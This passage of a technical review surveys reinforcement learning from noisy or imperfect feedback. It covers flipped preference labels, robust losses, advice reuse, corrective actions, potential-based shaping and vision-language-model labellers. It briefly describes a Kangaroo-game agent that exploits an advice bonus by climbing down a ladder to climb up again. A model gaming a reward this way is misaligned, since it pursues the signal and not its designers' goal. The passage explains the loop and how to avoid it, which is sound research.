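The researchers tested the prediction on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluations, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. In Llama-3.1 8B's internal representations, the distance between the two clusters was 5.1 for the first set and 18.3 for the second. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates on the second set, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained to follow instructions separated the clusters better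 and was more robust, while a smaller model did worse on both. A designer could measure this distance before deciding whether to use a robust loss. However, the test resembles sorting statements into two classes, and open-ended answers may not separate as clearly.

Im and Li suggest that their result also holds when flip rates vary between examples, with $e$ as the average flip rate, but this can't be true for every pattern of errors. If most of the flips are in one cluster, most of that cluster's labels can be wrong while the average stays low.

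*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined how noise changes the benefit of more comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the labels used to train much smaller reward models. About a third of the noisy labels contradicted the noiseless order. The best achievable reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% with noiseless ones. For a model nearly three times as large, the figures were 96.3% and 98.9%.

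Those percentages describe the shape of the curve but don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward. In the theory, noise can lower the curve by a constant factor without changing its shape. The errors were also mostly on close pairs, so a teacher who flipped a third of all labels at random would be a harder test.

### Corrupted preferences for robot policies

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) apply DPO to diffusion policies, which control a robot by starting from a random action and refining it in several steps. They treat the refinement steps as part of the robot's decision, so that DPO's probability ratios apply to the whole process.

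RoDiF's robust loss treats each comparison as a vote for policies that favour the preferred behaviour. While ordinary DPO tries to satisfy every comparison, RoDiF requires only a share $1-\gamma$ of the votes, where $\gamma$ is an upper estimate of the error rate. The policy can therefore disagree with the remaining comparisons with little penalty. RoDiF makes no assumption about which labels are wrong.

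In a task called Avoid, a robot arm must pass obstacles on the left, which the original policy did only 20% of the time. Vatsa and colleagues compared RoDiF with three variants of DPO that have no special protection against flips. The table shows how often the arm reached the finish line.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 76% | 77% | 78% |
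| IPO | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| SimPO | 43% | 10% | 27% |

RoDiF did best throughout, and all of its successful runs passed on the left. IPO and SimPO both did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large. On two harder tasks, the gains were smaller and noise reduced them more. When stacking blocks, the robot followed the preferred order 26% of the time before training, 52% after training on clean labels, and 41% after training with 30% of labels flipped.

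The experiment made the errors easier to handle in two ways. In Avoid and one other task, Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ according to the true flip rate, although a fixed value of 0.45 worked in the remaining three. They also paired every preferred recording with every rejected one, so each recording appeared in many comparisons and correct labels could outweigh the flipped ones.

### Guarantees for several imperfect sources

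Adding more annotators averages out their independent errors, but it can't remove a bias they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how these two effects combine. In each of $K$ episodes, the agent and a fixed reference policy each act once, and $M$ sources each judge which behaviour was better. Regret is the gap between the best possible chance of beating the reference and the agent's chance, summed over all episodes.

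An ideal teacher would prefer the agent's behaviour with some probability, and each source may deviate from it. Shi and colleagues assume that the deviations of any one source add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. If the agent knows how its environment works, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward. No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. More sources shrink the first term but not the second.

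Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can be far worse, with regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. For 10,000 episodes, four sources and $\omega=10$, the formulas give regret of about 60 for Shi and colleagues' algorithm and 1,000 for pooling, ignoring constants. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still uncertain, because a small bias could distort those estimates most. If the agent must also learn how its environment works, the regret includes another term that grows with $\sqrt{K}$. Extra sources don't reduce that term, because they judge the same behaviour and provide no new experience of the environment.

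The result is purely theoretical and relies on strong assumptions. The sources' random errors must be independent, and the formula that turns reward differences into preference probabilities must be known. The limit on total deviation is the hardest to meet. A source that is off by five percentage points in every episode reaches $\omega=500$ after 10,000 episodes, and the total keeps growing in proportion to $K$, so the bound no longer ensures that the agent approaches the best policy. A teacher whose preferences keep drifting would cause the same problem. The designer must also supply an upper limit for $\omega$, and if the true value is higher, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret cannot exceed $K$.

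## Suggested actions and written advice

Unlike a comparison, a suggestion names an action the agent can take at the next step, such as braking or turning left. Good suggestions can therefore save a lot of trial and error, but a bad one can make the agent act wrongly right away, before other labels can outweigh it.

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) describes four ways advice can enter training. It can override the agent's choice for one step, change the probabilities in its policy, change its estimates of how valuable actions are, or add to its reward. An error in the reward or the value estimates can last much longer than an override, because it spreads to every state from which the agent can reach the state where it occurred.

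### How far to trust an adviser

Changing the policy's probabilities is called policy shaping. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, have the adviser vote on whether an action was right or wrong. The method assumes that each vote is correct with probability $C$, the adviser's consistency. If $\Delta$ is the number of votes for an action minus the number against, the probability that the action is right is

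$$P=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This is Bayes' rule for an action that starts out equally likely to be right or wrong. Each net vote multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 for $C=0.8$ and 1.5 for $C=0.6$. Two net votes give odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence, at $C=0.8$, but 2.25 to 1, or 69%, at $C=0.6$. After two net votes, an agent that assumes $C=0.8$ when the true value is 0.6 is 94% confident in conclusions that are wrong 31% of the time.

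The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose it has two actions, and its experience gives the one with the votes a 20% chance of being better. Assuming $C=0.8$ raises that chance to 80%, so the agent now prefers that action. Assuming $C=0.6$ raises it to only 36%, so the agent still prefers the other one.

Even if the assumed $C$ is too high, more votes eventually favour the right action, provided the adviser's errors are independent and the true $C$ is above one half. But if the adviser repeats the same mistake in the same state, more votes strengthen the preference for the wrong action. For example, five wrong votes at an assumed $C$ of 0.8 give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong action. A single $C$, like a single flip rate for comparisons, cannot represent errors concentrated in a few states.

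Dagenais and David let each piece of advice have its own degree of uncertainty. Their task is Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Before training, an adviser rates some of the cells from −2 to 2, and the method adjusts the agent's probability of moving into each rated cell. The agent can move in four directions, so each move starts with a probability of 25%. A warning about a hole lowers the chance of stepping into it to about 8% if the stated uncertainty is 0.2, but only to 22% if it is 0.8. At zero uncertainty, the formula lowers that chance to zero, so an agent that followed it exactly would never find out that a warning was wrong.

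Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes on a 12-by-12 grid, with 30 runs per setting. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the total reward equals the number of successful episodes. An agent without advice succeeded 607 times.

| Stated uncertainty | Oracle, all cells | Oracle, holes and goal only | Human, 10% of cells | Human, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
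| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

The oracle is a script that knows the whole map. A person who rated a tenth of the cells did about as well as the oracle at several levels, perhaps because people can save their ratings for the cells that matter. Dagenais and David credit human creativity but warn that their own practice with advising strategies may have influenced the results.

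The advice itself was the same at every level of uncertainty. The experiment therefore measured how much performance fell when an agent distrusted good advice, which was a lot, but didn't test what happens when an agent trusts bad advice.

### Advice that the agent stores and reuses

People can't advise an agent at every step, so some methods store each suggestion and apply it again in similar states. A stored error can then recur long after the adviser made it. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, studied this reuse with a trained network that gave advice at half of the steps. The tasks were Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole; Inverted Pendulum, a similar task with adjustable force; and Ant, a four-legged walking robot. They also used a version of Ant that hid the speed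 of the robot's body.

Deciding which states are similar is the hard part. Exact matches almost never occur, and in Ant there were none. An older method sorts states into clusters and reuses advice within each cluster. Ant's state consists of 105 numbers, but the method's usual rule for choosing the number of clusters gave only two, so advice for one posture could be reused in very different ones. The agent reused advice about 142,000 times on average.

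Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with a neural network that summarises the last 16 states. The agent looks up the stored summaries most like the current one and reuses their actions if those actions roughly agree. This improved early learning on all the tasks. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from training the network to predict a teacher's actions before the agent's training began.

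Reusing advice caused errors even when the adviser made none, because advice that was right in the state where it was given could be wrong in the state where the agent applied it. On Inverted Pendulum, the agent's performance suffered later in training, probably because it was averaging stored actions that didn't suit the current state. On Ant, a looser definition of similarity sped up early learning but kept the agent from settling on a good policy.

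Liang and Cruz tested a fallible adviser only on Ant, where its accuracy was 90% instead of 100%. They report that their method was sensitive to the errors, as the older methods were, because it finds relevant advice without checking its quality. They kept the frequency of advice fixed, so the study can't show whether a fallible adviser is safer when it gives advice less often.

How an agent combines stored advice probably affects how much errors matter. In Cart-Pole, the agent takes a majority vote among five stored actions, which would reduce a 10% error rate to under 1% if the errors were independent. In Ant, it averages the five actions, and at a 10% error rate at least one of them would be wrong 41% of the time. The requirement that the actions roughly agree would catch only some of those cases. A noisy adviser might have done much less harm in Cart-Pole than in Ant.

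### Corrections combined with a rough reward

An agent can detect bad advice more easily if it has another source of information. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines corrections with a proxy reward, a formula that only approximates what the designer wants. The adviser watches a short recording of the agent, picks a moment and names a better action, which is easier than demonstrating the whole task. The advisers labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps.

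Their method, ICoPro, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the total future reward the agent expects after taking it. If the adviser suggests $a^*$, the loss is

$$L=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a)\big]-Q(s,a^*)$$

where $m(a)$ is 0 for the suggested action and 0.05 for every other. Suppose the suggested action has a value of 1.00 and the best alternative 1.20. The loss is then 0.25, and it falls to zero once the suggested action leads by 0.05. A wrong correction can therefore put a bad action narrowly ahead, but the loss stops pushing after that.

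ICoPro first trains the agent on the corrections alone until it agrees with 98% of them, so the agent also learns most of the wrong ones. ICoPro then trains on the corrections and the proxy reward together, which gives the agent a chance to unlearn actions that turn out badly. In states without corrections, ICoPro also trains the agent to stay close to its own recent choices.

Most of the experiments used partly trained agents as advisers. In the table, "corrections only" means ICoPro without the phase that uses the reward. The figures are average scores in three Atari games.

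| Game | Adviser | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

Jiang and colleagues then replaced some of the corrections with random actions in Seaquest, Boxing and a driving simulation. ICoPro still performed well when less than 25% were random. When half were random, it performed much better than the adviser, but an adviser who acts at random half the time is easy to beat.

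Random errors do less harm in suggested actions than in comparisons because they are spread over many wrong actions. If half of an adviser's comparisons are random, the right answer still gets 75% of the labels and the wrong one 25%, a ratio of 3 to 1. Seaquest and Boxing have 18 possible actions, so if half of the suggestions are random, the right action gets about 53% of them and each of the others about 3%, a ratio of 19 to 1. The agent seldom sees the same state twice, so it benefits from this only if it generalises across similar states.

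A less skilled adviser is a harder test than random errors, because its mistakes follow a pattern and it corrects the agent at worse moments. ICoPro still worked in most cases, but getting more corrections from a weak adviser tended to lower the agent's score. When the errors were random, more corrections mainly made the results less variable. Patterned and random errors in comparisons differ in the same way.

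Jiang and colleagues also collected 500 corrections from people on each of two tasks. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, ICoPro scored 7.8, while an agent that only imitated the corrections scored −11.3. In the driving simulation, the proxy reward penalised only crashes. With people's corrections added, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which it never did with that reward alone. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for the imitation-only agent.

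### The ladder that an agent kept climbing

Advice can be sensible in every state it covers and still teach the wrong behaviour. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) give an example from a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With no enemies in the game, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without advice. They then advised it to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the estimated value of climbing so that it would follow the advice. The agent began to climb down the ladder so that it could climb up again.

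Their method for applying advice shows how such a loop can arise. It keeps the value of the suggested action at least a small margin $\delta$ above that of every alternative. The agent also sees the game in simplified terms, in which every position on a ladder can count as the same state. Let $V$ be the value of climbing in that state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount, a number just below 1 that reduces the value of rewards for each step of delay. Moving down one rung leads back to the same state, so it is worth $\gamma V$. The rule then requires

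$$V\ge \gamma V+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V\ge\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the value of climbing is at least 100 times the margin, even if climbing earns no reward. An agent at the top can get most of that value by stepping back onto the ladder, so it turns around if it expects less from walking on to the baby.

The harm is harder to see in the study's measurements. Golivand and colleagues tested the trained agent against three rules written by the language model GPT-5. The agent followed all three with no help, with the ladder advice alone and with extra hand-written rewards alone, but only two with both the advice and the extra rewards. The loop is therefore a useful warning, but the study doesn't show how often it occurs.

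Advice worked better when the agent asked for it. In a version of the game with a hostile monkey, agents without help followed one of four rules, and the ladder advice didn't increase that number. Agents that could request up to three suggestions in states where they were most uncertain followed three rules. They followed all four when the adviser also stated the condition that made the action right, such as being on a ladder.

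### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to reward progress without creating a loop. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Climbing earns a bonus, and going back down costs about as much. To see the effect on a whole episode, add up the discounted bonuses along a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$:

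$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the episode ends, the first term is zero because the designer sets the potential of any final state to zero. If it never ends, the first term shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is below 1. The total in both cases is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses change the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

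A ladder with two states, bottom and top, shows the difference. The agent can finish from the top for a reward of 3, and $\gamma=0.9$. An ordinary bonus adds 1 to the reward for each climb. A potential-based bonus, with a potential of 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, adds 0.9 for each climb and subtracts 1 for each descent.

| Plan, starting at the bottom | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
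|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, then finish | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Climb up and down forever | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

Under the ordinary bonus, circling earns $1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots$, or about 5.3, more than finishing earns. Under the potential-based bonus, a round trip earns $0.9-0.9\times1=0$. The agent still gets an immediate reward for climbing, so the advice can guide its early learning, but the agent has no reason to go back down.

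The guarantee also holds when the advice is mistaken, whether the potentials come from a person, a formula or a vision-language model. If the designer gives a dead end a high potential, the agent may waste time there, but with enough exploration it can still learn the best policy. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the idea to advice about actions rather than states.

Potential-based shaping preserves only the policy that is best under the underlying reward. If that reward comes from a model that has learned to give high rewards to flailing, the best policy is still to flail. The proof also applies only to the final optimum, and a real training run may stop long before reaching it.

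### Written advice for language models

Language models can use written advice, which can explain what went wrong as well as give a better answer. *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis et al., 2025) uses such advice to rewrite a model's prompt without changing the model. In its method, RPO, an assistant talks with simulated users, for example to book a hotel. A second model comments on each turn, predicting how the user will feel and whether the task will succeed, and suggests improvements. A third model uses the comments to rewrite the assistant's prompt, and the cycle repeats. RPO raised the assistant's success rate from 42% to 62%, averaged over five choices of model for the commenting and rewriting.

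RPO also receives an external signal of how well the conversations went. Lin and colleagues flipped this signal 20%, 40% or 60% of the time without changing the process that writes the comments. Performance stayed close to the result without flipping at 20% and 40% but declined at 60%, when most of the signals were wrong.

Lin and colleagues credit the comments on individual turns, which don't depend on the external signal and so remain useful when it is wrong. Selection may also have helped. In each cycle, RPO writes two new prompts and keeps the one that scores higher on separate conversations, which would remove a bad rewrite as long as those scores were accurate. Each setting had four runs, each tested on 100 conversations, so the standard error from the conversations alone is about 2.5 percentage points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

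Written advice can also help train the model itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, start from GRPO, an algorithm that has a model answer each problem several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. MulFeRL asks another model for written advice only in that case. It then proceeds as follows:

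1. The advising model describes the main mistake and suggests how to fix it.
2. The model in training reads the advice and writes eight new answers.
3. A verifier marks them. If some are right, MulFeRL trains on the difference between the right and wrong answers.
4. If all eight are right, it trains the model to prefer them to the failed answers from the previous round.
5. If all eight are wrong, it asks for advice once more, then gives up on the problem without changing the model.

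The advice therefore never serves as a reward. Bad advice usually produces more wrong answers, which waste computing time but don't affect the model. The results with different advisers suggest that this protection works. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Plain GRPO, which uses no advice, reached 61.2%.

| Source of the advice | SDPO | RLTF | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
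|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The original version of the model in training | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

The other three methods use advice more broadly. SDPO, for example, trains the model to imitate the answers it gives after reading the advice. With the weakest adviser, all three did worse than plain GRPO. MulFeRL matched plain GRPO with the same adviser, though it needed more computing time. But a weak adviser's advice may be vague rather than false, so the table can't show how much false advice MulFeRL tolerates.

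MulFeRL has less protection against verifier mistakes. If the verifier passes each wrong answer with 5% probability, independently of the others, a group of eight wrong answers has a 34% chance of containing at least one false positive. A problem the model can't solve gets up to three such groups, which raises the chance to as much as 71%. After a false positive, MulFeRL would stop asking for advice and train the model to repeat the wrong answer.

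## Labels from vision-language models in control tasks

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to compare 10,000 pairs of clips in about ten hours. A person would need about 50 hours at the pace Lee, Smith and Abbeel managed as teachers. Depending on the task, between 19% and 31% of Gemini's answers were wrong. Newer and larger models probably make fewer mistakes, but a training run needs thousands of labels, so researchers often choose small, cheap models that make more.

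### From two images to a reward

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, introduced the pipeline that several later methods build on. The designer writes a short goal, such as "to open the drawer". The program then repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores a camera image of each step.
2. The program draws two stored images at random and asks the vision-language model to describe each one and compare how well they achieve the goal.
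3. A second prompt repeats that description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The reward model trains on the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, leaving out pairs labelled −1.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's output with PEBBLE.

Wang and colleagues tried this on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. On every task except the cloth, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on labels from a perfect script, and on Sweep Into they did better. The script's labels for Sweep Into came from a programmed reward that includes a bonus for grasping the cube, but the arm can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. The vision-language model was told to consider only the distance between cube and hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its labels matched the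 real goal more closely as a result. Some labels that count as errors against the programmed reward may therefore have helped.

Agents also did worse on all seven tasks when Wang and colleagues had the vision-language model score single images from 0 to 1 instead of comparing images. On the drawer task, the vision-language model probably gave most images a 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Skipping the description in step 2 and asking for a label straight away lowered success on three of four tasks.

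### Where the errors come from

Many errors occur with pairs of images that look alike. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by how much the two images differed in progress towards the goal, and wrong or undecided answers generally became rarer as the difference grew. Qwen's labels on CartPole showed the same benign pattern.

Vision-language models also often prefer one of two clips of similar quality for no valid reason, according to a 2024 finding by Guan and colleagues cited in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Such pairs are common early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds and most pairs show two failures.

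Sometimes an image lacks the information needed to label it correctly. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that a single fixed camera flattens the scene, so even a perfect observer might not be able to give the right label. The robot's arm can also hide the object it is handling. Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in the simulated images so that the model would focus on the object, but an image without the arm can't show whether the gripper has moved closer. Some pairs of images also have no obvious right answer. For example, one image may show a nearly open door whose handle the gripper has lost, and the other may show the gripper firmly holding the handle of a door that has hardly moved.

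The order of the images can affect a vision-language model's label more than their content does. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from each of seven tasks and had a small model compare every image with every other, in both orders. They used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for the rest.

| Task | Picked the second image | Correct labels |
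|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 81% | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 94% | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 47.7% |
| Open a door | 89% | 48.5% |
| Open a microwave | 40% | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | 41% | 70.2% |
| Flip a light switch | 56% | 60.4% |

Always choosing the second image would give 49.5% accuracy. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000, but judging from the totals, about 90% of those choices were correct. On the drawer task, by the same calculation, only about a third of its first-image choices were correct.

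A bias toward the second image does less harm than its size suggests, because the program draws the images in random order and the bias favours the worse image as often as the better one. Like randomly flipped labels, it shrinks the learned gap without reversing it. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would remove the effect, but it would leave at most 639 of the 4,950 different pairs on the window task.

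### Verdicts, preferences and advice

A model can also judge a single action or suggest a better one. Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, compared these types of feedback in six domains:

- Cliff Walking, Door Key and Four Rooms are small grid worlds.
- HierarchyCraft is a crafting game described in text, with 201 possible actions.
- ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.
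- Robomimic is a simulated robot arm that has to lift an object.

In most domains, the researchers computed the right answers from an optimal policy. For Robomimic, where the possible movements can't all be listed, they used an approximation based on a trained expert. They didn't train any agents on the feedback, so the study measures only the feedback's accuracy.

The table gives accuracy first for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest language model, and then for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason before answering. Both read text descriptions. A verdict labels one action as the best available or not, a preference picks the better of two actions, action advice names the best action, and goal advice names the best next state.

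| Domain | Verdict | Preference | Action advice | Goal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 61% / 98% | 33% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 37% / 100% |
| Door Key | 78% / 100% | 66% / 98% | 44% / 99% | — |
| Four Rooms | 59% / 81% | 59% / 75% | 32% / 78% | — |
| HierarchyCraft | 81% / 91% | 51% / 89% | 58% / 78% | — |
| ALFWorld | 76% / 76% | 49% / 83% | 60% / 83% | — |
| Robomimic | 47% / 46% | 55% / 56% | 1% / 0% | — |

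Li and Zhong conclude that verdicts and preferences are generally the easiest labels to give accurately, especially for models that don't reason first. Part of the difference comes from how often a guess succeeds. Door Key has five actions. If only one is right, guessing an action succeeds 20% of the time, while calling every action wrong gives 80% correct verdicts, slightly above Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. The small models did tend to call actions wrong and to prefer whichever action came first.

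Larger models had other problems. In Cliff Walking, where only the number of steps to the goal counts, R1 sometimes rejected the best action because that action passed too close to the cliff. A person might well reject it too, so this is more a difference in standards than a mistake.

Li and Zhong also tested four vision-language models on images from Door Key and Robomimic. The best of them got 61% of Door Key preferences right. A text model about the same size as the largest vision-language model they could run themselves got 75%. The weaker vision-language models often misread which way the agent was facing or where the walls were. For the robot arm in Robomimic, images worked better than lists of coordinates. Models got up to 82% of preferences right from images and at most 67% from text.

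That advantage didn't extend to other types of feedback on the same arm. No vision-language model named the right action, and at most 5% of their corrections to an action were right. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL gave the right verdict on only 4% of actions. Adding the recent history to the prompt raised this to 62%, so the 4% is a poor measure of how well the model could see. Li and Zhong also counted badly formatted answers as wrong. A designer who measured only a model's preferences couldn't tell how unreliable its verdicts were.

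### Ratings and mean absolute error

ERL-VLM, the method in Luu and colleagues' rating paper, uses Gemini to rate one clip or image at a time, for example as bad, average or good. Two failures can then both be rated bad, without an artificial difference between them. The method also replaces cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which limits the influence of labels that contradict the reward model.

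With two possible labels, the absolute error is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the label. Its gradient with respect to the model's logit has size $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for cross-entropy. When $p$ is 1%, these sizes are about 0.01 and 0.99, so the label has almost no effect on training under absolute error.

Absolute error also copes with random flips without knowing the flip rate. Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the right answer and $e$ the share of flipped labels. The average loss is

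$$(1-e)(1-q)+e\,q = e+(1-2e)(1-q)$$

For any $e$ below one half, this is lowest at $q=1$, as with clean labels. The drawback is that absolute error pushes the reward model towards certainty in whichever option most labels favour, however small the majority. If a teacher prefers flailing in 60% of the pairs that show it, the reward model's preference for flailing is pushed towards 100%.

ERL-VLM did better than the competing methods on six of seven kinds of task, which covered a simulated robot arm and household chores. When Luu and colleagues removed its improvements one at a time on the robot arm, switching from absolute error back to cross-entropy generally hurt most, though each result averages only three runs. Label smoothing didn't help. The benefit of absolute error largely disappeared when the labels were comparisons. It gave RL-VLM-F only a slight gain, which Luu and colleagues take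 as a sign that ambiguous questions were a bigger problem than wrong labels. Müller and Kudenko found no gain from it on four tasks, and suggest that the reason may be their model's preference for the second image, rather than more arbitrary noise.

Gemini's ratings still contained many errors for the loss to handle. Among clips from successful runs that Gemini rated good or bad, 90% of the ratings were correct on Sweep Into, but only 65% on the drawer task and 67% on Soccer. Two rating levels worked best for Sweep Into, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task, where the drawer can be partly open. Four levels made results worse on both tasks.

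### Dropping ties and adding dropout

PLARE, the method that used Gemini's 10,000 comparisons, trains the policy directly on recorded behaviour without a reward model. Gemini receives three frames from each clip. Luu and colleagues tested leaving out pairs that Gemini labelled equal. They also tested adjusting dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step and so makes individual labels harder to memorise.

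| Task | Labels correct | Answers of "equal" | Success, ties kept | Success, ties dropped | Success, best dropout rate | Success, error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 3% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 11% | 62.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 36% | 51.1% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Door Open | 70% | 10% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

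Dropping ties helped on every task, and most on Plate Slide, where Gemini produced the most ties. Ties sometimes helped in B-Pref, but the script there labels a pair as a tie only when the true rewards are close. A vision-language model may label a pair as a tie because it can't detect the difference, and such a label trains the policy to treat a success and a failure as equally good.

The evidence for dropout is weaker. The best rate was 0.4 for Drawer Open and Plate Slide and 0.25 for the other two tasks, and the differences between rates were often smaller than the spread across the four runs. Luu and colleagues picked the best rate for each task by its measured success, which a designer without a success measure couldn't do. They also varied dropout only with Gemini's labels, so it might have helped just as much with clean ones.

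About 30% of labels were wrong on both Drawer Open and Sweep Into. Compared with error-free labels, these errors lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on Drawer Open and by more than 18 on Sweep Into.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a better labeller

A fast but less reliable labeller can handle most pairs of clips if a reliable one checks the doubtful cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes ROVED, which gets its fast labels from an embedding model. The model converts images and sentences into vectors, and the similarity between an image's vector and the goal's vector serves as a rough reward. ROVED adds up this reward over each clip in a pair and labels the one with the higher total as preferred. A label takes under 0.009 seconds, compared with about five seconds for an answer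 from Gemini.

ROVED then applies RIME's two thresholds, but it sends some of the pairs that fall between them to the reliable labeller, up to 32 for every 128 new pairs, instead of discarding them all. The labeller's answers train the reward model and correct the embedding model, which learns at the same time to infer the robot's action from the images before and after it.

On most of eight robot arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE's performance with half as many reliable labels. It needed about two-thirds fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on the drawer task. When ROVED started with an embedding model already corrected on a door task, it needed 2,500 reliable labels for the drawer task, compared with 25,000 for PEBBLE.

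Choosing which pairs to check explained only part of the improvement. When Ghosh and colleagues sent random pairs to the reliable labeller instead, success was lower than with the full method but could still exceed PEBBLE's with the same number of labels. Without corrections to the embedding model, success rose at first and then dropped.

The thresholds can still miss confident mistakes. If the embedding model and the reward model both overrate the same behaviour, their labels agree and nobody checks them. ROVED reduces this risk by starting with 250 reliable labels, which give the reward model some independent information before it receives the embedding model's labels.

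The reliable labeller can also be a vision-language model. With Gemini in that role, ROVED used 10,000 of Gemini's answers and did at least as well as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on only a few tasks because of the cost. Gemini is also least accurate when the images look alike, and such pairs may be common among those that ROVED classes as uncertain.

### Asking the same question several times

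Inconsistent answers from one model can reveal an unreliable label without a second labeller. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, Lin (2025) has a language model compare text descriptions of the same two states several times. All the answers go into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the fitted gap between the two scores is again the logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 for a four-to-one split, 0.41 for three to two and zero for an even split. The agent's reward is the change in score from one state to the next. When the model's answers split evenly, the two states have equal scores, so the agent gets no reward instead of a misleading one.

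Lin tested how many repeats this takes by adding random errors to copies of a correct dataset from a grid world with two locked doors. With 60% of comparisons correct, the agent learned nothing useful from one answer per pair, but with ten answers it came close to the best possible return. The errors in each copy were random, which is the most favourable case. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, ten answers favour the right state 63% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time, and split evenly the remaining 20%.

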